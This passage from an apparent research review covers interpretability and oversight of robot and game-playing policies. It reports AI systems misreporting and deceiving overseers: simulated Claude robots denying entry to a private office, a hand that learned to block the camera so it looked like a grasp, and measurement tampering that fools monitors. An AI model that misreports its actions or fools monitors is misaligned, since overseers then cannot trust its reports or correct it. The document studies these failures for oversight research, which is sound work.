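The larger Qwen2.5 invented content for slightly fewer black pictures than the smaller one, 40.4% against 45.8%. Its share of visual sycophancy still rose because it relied on the picture more often, so fewer of its inventions counted as language shortcuts. The larger Llama invented content much more often than the smaller one, 76.4% against 45.8%. Compression may explain part of the difference between sizes, because the 72-billion and 90-billion-parameter models were compressed to 4 bits and the smaller ones were not. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later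 stages of training explains the improvement in Qwen3-VL, but they can't separate it from other changes between generations.

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%. Those versions counted an answer as sycophantic if the model gave it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. But a model nearly always gives its own answer a higher probability than a fixed sentence, even when that answer is a refusal. The test came out positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached it, and 4,299 of those were refusals. The corrected share still depends on the VNS threshold, falling from 35.8% to 14.7% when the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 2.

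The error may also explain why an attempted fix failed. Hong and Quan had trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real pictures over its answers to black ones, but the share of black pictures for which it invented content then rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They had picked the training examples with the old rule. Almost two-thirds of the cases that rule counted as sycophancy in this model were refusals, so the training may well have taught it not to refuse.

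### What a registered blank proves

An overseer who reads only the answers would miss most visual sycophancy. Two people who knew nothing about the measurements read a sample of responses. In 20 of the 25 sycophantic cases they agreed on, they saw no sign that the picture had been blank. The sample is small, but it supports looking at more than the text.

A linear probe on the activations distinguished black pictures from real ones with an accuracy of at least 0.99 at the best layer of each of the nine models. The nine include Molmo2-4B, which the scheme labels perceptually blind in 42.8% of cases. "Blindness" is a misleading name for those cases, because the model's activations evidently encode the difference, even though the black picture often does little to make its answer more likely to mention it.

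Telling a black frame from a photograph is about the easiest task a probe could have. Hong and Quan conclude only that the model registers the absence of a picture. Their probe does not show that a model encodes the right answer when the picture is real, or that it uses the signal the probe detects. Some questions have a sensible answer without a picture, but such answers still count as invented. Most importantly, LAD and VNS hardly predict whether an answer to the real picture is correct, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56. They help a developer choose which part of a model to repair, but they would be poor at detecting individual errors.

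### A robot that denies where it has been

An embodied agent can also make false statements about what it did. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written hypotheticals, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, "despite knowing or suspecting it did", in 62 of 100.

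The knife case could be a failure of perception. A model that mistakes the knife for a toy, or doesn't register the toddler, needs better perception rather than better values. The denials are more worrying, because a model that knows or suspects it was in the office has registered at least part of the truth. But the figure of 62 doesn't separate knowing from suspecting. If the model was certain it was in the private office, the denial is a misreport. If it only suspected this, a flat denial overstates its confidence, which is a lesser fault.

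Even an overseer who was certain of what the model saw wouldn't know whether it was hiding a breach or giving the answer people expect from a well-behaved robot. The overseer could rerun the scenario with an office anyone may enter, and then with a door log the user can check. If the model's denials persisted when the office was open to anyone, that would suggest confusion or habit. Concealment would be the better explanation if the denials occurred only when the office was private and nobody could check. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the numbers aren't estimates of how often robots would do this in ordinary use.

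Other tests show a gap between text and action. *SayDo* (2026) reports that across six leading VLMs, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in a closed-loop robot simulation, where each movement changes what the model receives next. The rate rose in all eleven tasks. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model identified the hazard before it acted. Poor perception therefore can't be the main explanation for these episodes, although it may be in the Claude scenarios. They are also easier to oversee than the denials, because the model's statement is true and the action contradicts it. A program that reads the statement could stop the robot before it moves.

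### When the overseer has only the camera

All these tests depend on somebody knowing the truth. Hong and Quan knew which pictures were black, and a simulator can record which rooms a robot has entered. The overseer of a real robot may know only what the camera shows, which the robot can change.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and training rewarded the kind of behaviour they picked. Instead of grasping the ball, the hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

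The network did not need a plan to deceive or a representation of the people watching to behave this way, although from outside it looks like deliberate deception. Those people rewarded a convincing view, and training produced a movement that gave them one. Behaviour that reliably fools people is therefore not enough to establish intent either.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem, which they named eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault monitored by cameras. The AI contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The video would look fine, though the predictor's internal state might well encode the theft, because that helps it forecast what happens next. The owners want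 to train a second network, the reporter, to read this state and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

They can label only the scenes they understand. Training the reporter $R$ then amounts to minimising the number of disagreements with a person who watches the video:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{(s,\,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[R(s) \neq h(v)\big]$$

where $s$ is the predictor's internal state, $v$ is the video, $h(v)$ is the person's answer, and the bracket counts 1 for each disagreement. Two very different reporters do well by this measure. A direct translator reads from $s$ whether the diamond is there. A human simulator works out from $s$ what the video looks like, and gives the answer that a person watching it would give.

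If every label is correct, both reporters have zero loss, so the loss does not favour the truthful one. But if a thief fooled the person labelling ten of 1,000 scenes, the direct translator disagrees with ten labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the human simulator. It will keep reporting that the diamond is safe when a thief has fooled the person, which is when the owners most need to know that it isn't.

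A probe for "bowl on the plate" has the same weakness if people label its training frames by eye. It may learn to detect that the frame looks as if there is a bowl on the plate, even when there isn't one. This hardly matters for OpenVLA, because the current frame is all the model receives about the scene, and a good photograph of a bowl might fool the policy as well as the labeler. It matters for an agent with a memory, a force sensor or a second camera. Such an agent could encode that it swapped the bowl for a photograph, and the probe would still indicate a bowl.

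### Can a probe learn the truth anyway?

A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would believe, so it can only pick this up if the network already represents it as a direction. A policy trained to copy demonstrations has little reason to represent an observer's beliefs. The worry therefore applies less to it than to an agent trained on people's ratings, which would benefit from representing what looks good to them. Even so, any vision network is likely to represent how a scene looks, and in most training frames appearance predicts the labels as well as the truth does.

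Developers can also stage the deception. In a simulator, they know where every object is, so they can put a photograph of a bowl on the plate and label the frame "no bowl". The direct translator then has the lower loss. Christiano and his co-authors considered fixes of this kind and were not satisfied, because the reporter might learn to imitate a better-informed person instead of reporting what the model knows. It would then fail on a trick that this person would miss.

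That objection concerns the worst case, and experiments with existing language models are more encouraging. In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still recovered the correct answer, often even for questions harder than those the probes were trained on. But the models had also learned to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, so their training favored keeping the correct answer in a form that probes could read.

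In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built a closer test of how well methods detect what they call measurement tampering. An AI tampers with measurements when it makes several of them indicate success without achieving it. For the bowl, the measurements might be a camera, a scale under the plate and an object detector. An arm that presses on the scale and holds a photograph in front of the camera could make all three positive. A detection method needs some easier examples with trustworthy measurements, and must then separate real successes from faked ones among harder examples in which every measurement is positive.

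A model's activations may distinguish a real success from a faked one, because the two produce the same measurements for different reasons. On most of the four text datasets, the researchers' techniques beat simple baselines but did not reach the best possible performance. Someone could build a robot version in a simulator that records whether the bowl is really on the plate, and hold back one kind of tampering, such as the photograph, until the final test.

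## Goal representations in small game-playing agents

To predict what the arm will do with a bowl on the plate, an overseer needs to know the agent's goal as well as where the bowl is. The most direct evidence on whether activations reveal a goal comes from agents that play simple video games. Like a robot, most of these agents turn images into actions, and each action changes the next image. But their networks have a few million parameters, compared with billions in OpenVLA, so researchers can edit a network, run it through 10,000 levels and move any object in the game to see what changes.

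Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The game gives a reward for some event, such as collecting a coin, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely.

### Detecting cheese and pursuing it

Suppose an agent in a maze has activations that encode the position of a piece of cheese. These activations are a goal representation only if changing them also redirects the agent. A researcher can test this by editing them to encode a false position.

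If editing the activations that represent the cheese's position sends the agent to a false position, the agent uses those activations, but it may still be pursuing cheese. The edit may have changed only the cheese's represented position, just as wrong directions send a hungry person to the wrong shelf without changing what they want. An overseer who reads the cheese's position from such activations still doesn't know whether the agent will go for the cheese.

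### Coins and buzzsaws

In the game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The coin is the only source of reward, and a program generates a new layout for every level. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on this game. The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and has two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each action. The value function, or critic, estimates the chance that the agent will reach the coin, discounted slightly for the time it takes. Training uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's moves, but only the actor chooses actions.

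The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered the value estimate. They used a form of attribution called integrated gradients on the third of the network's five convolutional layers:

$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The method scales the activations up from zero and sums each activation's effect on the estimate along the way. The contributions therefore add up to the actual estimate minus the estimate with all activations at zero. If the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.6, a coin might contribute +0.35 and a buzzsaw −0.05.

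This gives a number for each of 32 channels at every position, which is too many to read. The researchers arranged the numbers from a few thousand frames in a table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. They put the positive and negative parts of $M$ in separate rows, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate $M$ by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a combination of channels that tend to contribute together, and $W$ records how much each combination contributes at each position. The combinations included features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

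The features helped explain some of the network's odd outputs. In one frame, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

To test the labels, the team edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction, multiplying the activations by $I - vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$ removes it. For each version of the agent, the table shows the share of 10,000 levels it failed from each cause.

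| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the agent's other abilities intact. This is much stronger evidence that a feature's label is correct than Sharma found for any single aircraft feature. But the agent still avoided many buzzsaws. The edit increased failures only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

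Hilton and colleagues also proposed a diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. They trained agents on different numbers of game levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features were interpretable. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 63% of new levels, and the researchers judged 20% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, agents completed 99% of new levels, and 84% of their features were judged interpretable. The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven" because the judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

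### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels whose layouts varied widely but always had a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It resembles the shortcuts of image classifiers, except that the agent keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the wrong thing. Their formal definition asks whether pursuit of some goal explains the behaviour better than an arbitrary policy does. For a path $\tau$ through the game, they compare

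$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $R$ runs over possible reward functions, $d$ over possible policies, and $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For one that wandered after its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. In larger environments, the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

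Counting coins can hide goal misgeneralisation, because an agent running right hits many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about solving this problem in the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The higher score doesn't show that the standard agent was pursuing the coin, because better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference.

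Langosco and colleagues' agents misgeneralised much less often when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. But a developer has to know which property to vary, since training on 100,000 different layouts did not help when the coin was always at the end.

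### Would the coin feature have warned an overseer?

The coin feature would probably have reassured an overseer. The network detected coins, and coins raised its value estimate, which looks like what an agent that pursues coins should do. Yet when researchers later moved the coin for Hilton's published agent, it ran past the coin too. (The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position.)

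In the training levels, the coin always appeared beside a wall at the end of the level. If the value estimate should rise by two points there, the network can add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for one of them and subtract one for the other. All these versions give the same estimate in training. Attribution can show which version the network learned, but even a large contribution from the coin may only mean that the coin predicts the end of the level.

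The critic may also represent a different goal from the actor. Langosco's team compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the team made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor kept running right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. An overseer who correctly read the critic's high values near the wall would still have been wrong about where the agent was going.

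*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) applies a similar method to Crafter, a survival game, changing one thing in a scene and recording how the value estimate responds. The critic used the agent's inventory of tools and materials to measure progress. This finding is only about the critic, and the actor could have learned something different. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a comparable gap between value and policy in agents built on language models.

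Removing the coin feature might have given a warning. If the agent still reached the end of ordinary levels, it evidently didn't need to detect coins to find its way. But Hilton's team reported editing only hazard features, and an overseer who was suspicious enough to try this could more easily have moved the coin.

If a policy is simple enough, reading all of it can reveal the problem without such a suspicion, but nobody can read a neural network's weights this way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree to reach a goal square while avoiding lava, with both always in the same place. The tree's rules showed that it had learned to solve only that layout. Moving the goal and lava confirmed this. However, the agent then got stuck, which by Langosco's definition is closer to losing skill than to pursuing a wrong goal.

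### Redirecting a maze agent

Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares.

The researchers tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the length of the path. The researchers concluded that the agent has at least two goals, and that being visually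 close to cheese helps activate one of them.

About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. By looking at these activations, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations of those channels with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% understates the channels' influence, since a new cheese position often calls for the same move. The channels also carry something besides the cheese's position, since the move sometimes changed even when the position was the same.

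Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could redirect the agent. The researchers set one position in one channel to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure reliability, they took the probability $p_t$ of each correct step on the direct path to the target and calculated the geometric mean:

$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n}$$

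In 13-by-13 mazes, the geometric mean probability of a correct step along the path to the target square, averaged over all targets, was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. This measures the agent's reliability per step, not the rate at which it reaches the target. On a ten-step path with a mean of 0.647, the chance of making every step correctly at the first attempt is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%, though the agent may still arrive after a detour. Redirection worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

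The researchers also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting the vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. An overseer therefore can't assume that if subtracting a vector suppresses a goal, adding it will strengthen that goal.

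Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from registering cheese at that spot. This suggests the edit acts on cheese detection, but it doesn't explain why the agent chooses the cheese or the corner. The 11 channels encode one possible destination and can redirect the agent, so they meet the working definition of a goal representation. But an overseer who monitored them would have expected the agent to go to the cheese even in the mazes where it went to the corner.

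### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead. Researchers have studied a Sokoban-playing network that is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next. It runs all three of its layers three times before each move, and its activations have a position for every square of the board.

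In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

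The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan in levels they built with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to discourage the short route and encourage the long one. Adding them in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

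These levels were purpose-built, but in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had tested a 1.29-million-parameter network of the same design on hard standard levels. The table compares how well their probes predicted the future with how often an edit along a probe's direction changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Successful edits |
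|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's moves, but using it to intervene hardly changes the agent's behaviour. Intervening with the probe for box pushes does change behaviour, and that probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually found a better one and followed it. Anyone who wants to control such an agent through its plan would have to keep intervening.

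Probes also located the plan imprecisely, because they gave weight to channels that only correlated with it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels represent the plan directly. High activation in a "push right" channel at a square means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe under the same, more lenient scoring. For the agent's own moves, editing the channels succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe.

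The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. In a row of five squares with a box on square 1 and the target on square 5, the network first activates "push right" next to the box and next to the target. Other weights extend the route forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet. If square 3 is a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the same weights spread the negative value along the row and erase the route. When a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the other. The team found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starts.

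The researchers argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Its internal preferences differ slightly from the reward. The game deducts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't encode a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Whether choosing the first route to connect counts as optimising depends partly on the definition. The 2024 study had found, with low confidence, no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans.

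In either case, an overseer can use the plan to see which box will go to which target before the agent touches the box, without having to find a separate activation for the goal. The weak results for the next-target probe suggest that there may not be one, since the destination is just the end of the route.

### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict a maze agent's goals without looking inside it. They trained 298 agents on pixel images to reach an object of one colour and shape, and trained many of these agents to reach a second object afterwards. Then they gave each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

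To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If a red cross scores 2, a red ring 1 and a black ring 0, the agent should choose the cross over the red ring 73% of the time and over the black ring 88% of the time. Among agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects.

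Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second object had none of the same features. They also tended to follow shape more than colour. But in an earlier experiment by Langosco's team, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so which feature agents follow depends on the objects or the training. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the order of training tasks alone, using a simple model of how training strengthens each feature. Developers of a robot policy could use the same idea to decide which old training tasks to test for.

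### From mazes to robots

These agents are smaller than a robot policy, but the difference in layout may matter more. A maze or a Sokoban board is a grid, and a convolutional network keeps a matching grid in its activations, so a researcher can find "cheese here" or "push right from here" by looking at them. A robot's destination is a position in three-dimensional space, and the network may spread it over many tokens. Bush's agent received a symbolic list of what was on each square instead of an image, and Taufeeque's received one pixel per square. Success at reading these agents' plans is therefore weak evidence about agents that must first work out where things are. Hilton's team also chose a network with five convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the object features in one layer.

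Each of the CoinRun, cheese and Sokoban agents also has one fixed task, so its goal can be part of the weights. A robot policy gets its task from an instruction and has to hold it somewhere in its activations. That might make the goal easier to find, because researchers can change the instruction without changing the image. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an early study of this kind of agent, probes language models for goals and plans as they navigate a grid.

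*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that receives its goal as an input and learns to represent places and goals in the same space. When the researchers made the representation of one patch of the environment match that of the goal, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it also reached the real goal. If a robot told to fetch a bowl picks its destination this way, it could head for anything its encoder represents much like the bowl.

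## What robot policies represent about instructions, objects and actions

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts on the simulated LIBERO tasks but fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. LIBERO tests policies on their training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds and almost the same starting positions, so a policy that reaches for a remembered spot can still score well.

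### What breaks when the scene changes

When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the objects further from their usual places, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every time, and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 8% to 38% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. Many failures looked like replayed movements. When the researchers swapped a bottle of salad dressing for alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. The arm also fetched the bottle when the instruction read "fdsgfdsgsd".

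*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven aspects of the tasks one at a time. The table shows success rates for four of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
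| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |

The last column combines two changes: adding extra objects and moving the target object. When these were tested separately, adding objects hardly affected $\pi_0$ and several other policies, but moving the target lowered success a lot.

OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle reworded instructions well, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model's success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

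Policies have improved since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy averages 87.8% across the seven kinds of change, and $\pi_{0.5}$ about 86%. It lists moved cameras and large rearrangements as unsolved, so a policy with a good average can still have the weakness that matters here. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer robustness benchmark, measures how far each policy's score drops from its score on unchanged scenes.

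Narrow training data makes such shortcuts likely, but a benchmark can't show what a policy computes when it fails. The arm might miss a moved bowl because the policy never located the bowl, or because the policy located it but didn't use the location to guide the movement.

### Copying one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tried to separate these cases in a study of more than 420,000 rollouts. They used injection, writing the activations recorded during task A into the same policy while it attempted task B:

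$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}, \qquad \ell \in \mathcal{L}$$

Here $H$ is the set of activations, $t$ is the time step, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of overwritten layers, which in $\pi_{0.5}$ were two layers of the action expert. The team overwrote all 50 positions that encode the chunk of movements at every step, while the images and the instruction still came from task B. They reasoned that the arm should find the cup in the new scene if the activations encoded an idea such as "pick up the cup", but should follow the path from task A if they encoded a path.

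To score the result, they compared the direction of each injected movement with the directions of the movements from the two original runs:

$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big)$$

A positive value means the movement is more like task A. Values within 0.05 of zero count as ties, and the override rate is the share of the remaining steps that resemble A. Suppose that, of ten steps, four resemble A, one resembles B and five are ties. The override rate is 4/5, or 80%. If the calculation included the ties, and only one of them was slightly above zero, the rate would be 5/10, or 50%.

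| Model | Success at task B | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties barely affect the result for $\pi_{0.5}$ but greatly change the one for X-VLA. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of steps that were ties, and including them lowers it to 39.5%. The 52.8% in the table comes from a different measure, the velocity of the robot's hand. GR00T's 6.7% also uses hand velocity. Few of its runs were ties, so most of the drop from 57.0% must come from the change of measure. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the VLM.

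The team repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot arm. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the other was to stack a grey block on a blue one.

| Condition | Arm stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Arm moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Other task's activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

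In all 26 trials with the toy's activations, the arm first reached for the toy. The eight trials that don't count went wrong after the gripper failed to hold the toy.

The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on whatever was there, which was often nothing. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

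### A stored programme or a recording?

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies contain "coordinate-bound motor programs", or paths tied to fixed positions in the workspace. However, the injection may just have replayed recorded movements.

The action expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ has 18 layers, and the researchers overwrote the last two. All that remains after them is a fixed output step, which turns the activations into directions for adjusting the noisy chunk. Let $v_k$ be the direction in round $k$ of ten, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ the starting noise in the two runs. With every $v_k$ taken from the recording, the resulting movement is

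$$a = \epsilon_B + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

Nothing in task B's scene affects this result. If the starting noise is also the same, the policy outputs exactly the movement it produced in task A. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the recorded noise on the real arm. The arm was therefore receiving recorded commands and would have gone to the recorded position whatever the policy had learned. Playing back the motor commands without a neural network should also have scored 50 of 50.

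The trials without injection may be the most informative ones on the real arm. Given the instruction for the recorded task, the normal policy reached for the displaced object, so on that arm it was using the object's current position.

The controls do not rule out replay. Random activations failed to produce task A, but they contain no recording to replay. The team also blended recorded and live activations. When the recorded share was 25%, 4 of 35 runs followed task A, and at 50%, 34 of 35 did. Blending at two consecutive layers compounds, which can make the change look sudden. If those layers mostly pass on what they receive, a 25% blend leaves about 56% of the live signal (0.75 × 0.75), and a 50% blend leaves 25%. The change from task B to task A therefore happens about where we would expect from simple averaging.

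In one test, the override rate was 100% when the recorded steps were in order and 87% when they were shuffled. The measure evidently depends mostly on the general direction of task A's movements, so a high score does not require an ordered sequence of steps.

The benchmarks are better evidence that policies remember locations, because they don't overwrite anything. Some of Grant and colleagues' results without injection also suggest this. On one simulated task, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive set but succeeded on 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring sets. A more informative injection would change only an early layer of the expert, and only at the start of a run. The later layers could then respond to the new scene, and the researchers could see whether the arm corrected its path.

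### Encoding an instruction without following it

A linear probe on a policy's late layers can classify the type of prompt the policy received, such as a normal instruction, an empty prompt or one that forbids the task, with over 99% accuracy. But $\pi_{0.5}$ didn't use the decodable prohibition when it acted. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% when they told it to do the task.

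The policy did use other parts of the instruction, as the results with an empty prompt show.

| Tasks | $\pi_{0.5}$, correct prompt | $\pi_{0.5}$, empty prompt | OpenVLA-OFT, correct prompt | OpenVLA-OFT, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene usually reveals the task | 91.0% | 31.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Several goals possible in one scene | 92.6% | 5.8% | 98.0% | 12.0% |

Both policies depend on the instruction much more when the image alone doesn't determine the goal. SmolVLA depends on it even in the easier tasks, where an empty prompt reduced its success from 89.2% to zero. $\pi_{0.5}$ uses instructions but apparently ignores the word "not". This is unsurprising, since demonstrations of people carrying out instructions don't require a policy to learn what a prohibition means. Changing the object's name also had no detectable effect on where $\pi_{0.5}$'s hand ended up.

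An overseer who plans to rely on the instruction "don't touch the knife" should test it on the robot, because the robot may not follow it even if a probe detects the prohibition in the policy's activations.

### Restoring a goal without an instruction

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and edited the VLM's activations to restore the goal. They computed each edit from runs of the same task with the true instruction. The table gives the number of successes at the chosen task with each model's most successful edit.

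| Model | Filler only | True instruction | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
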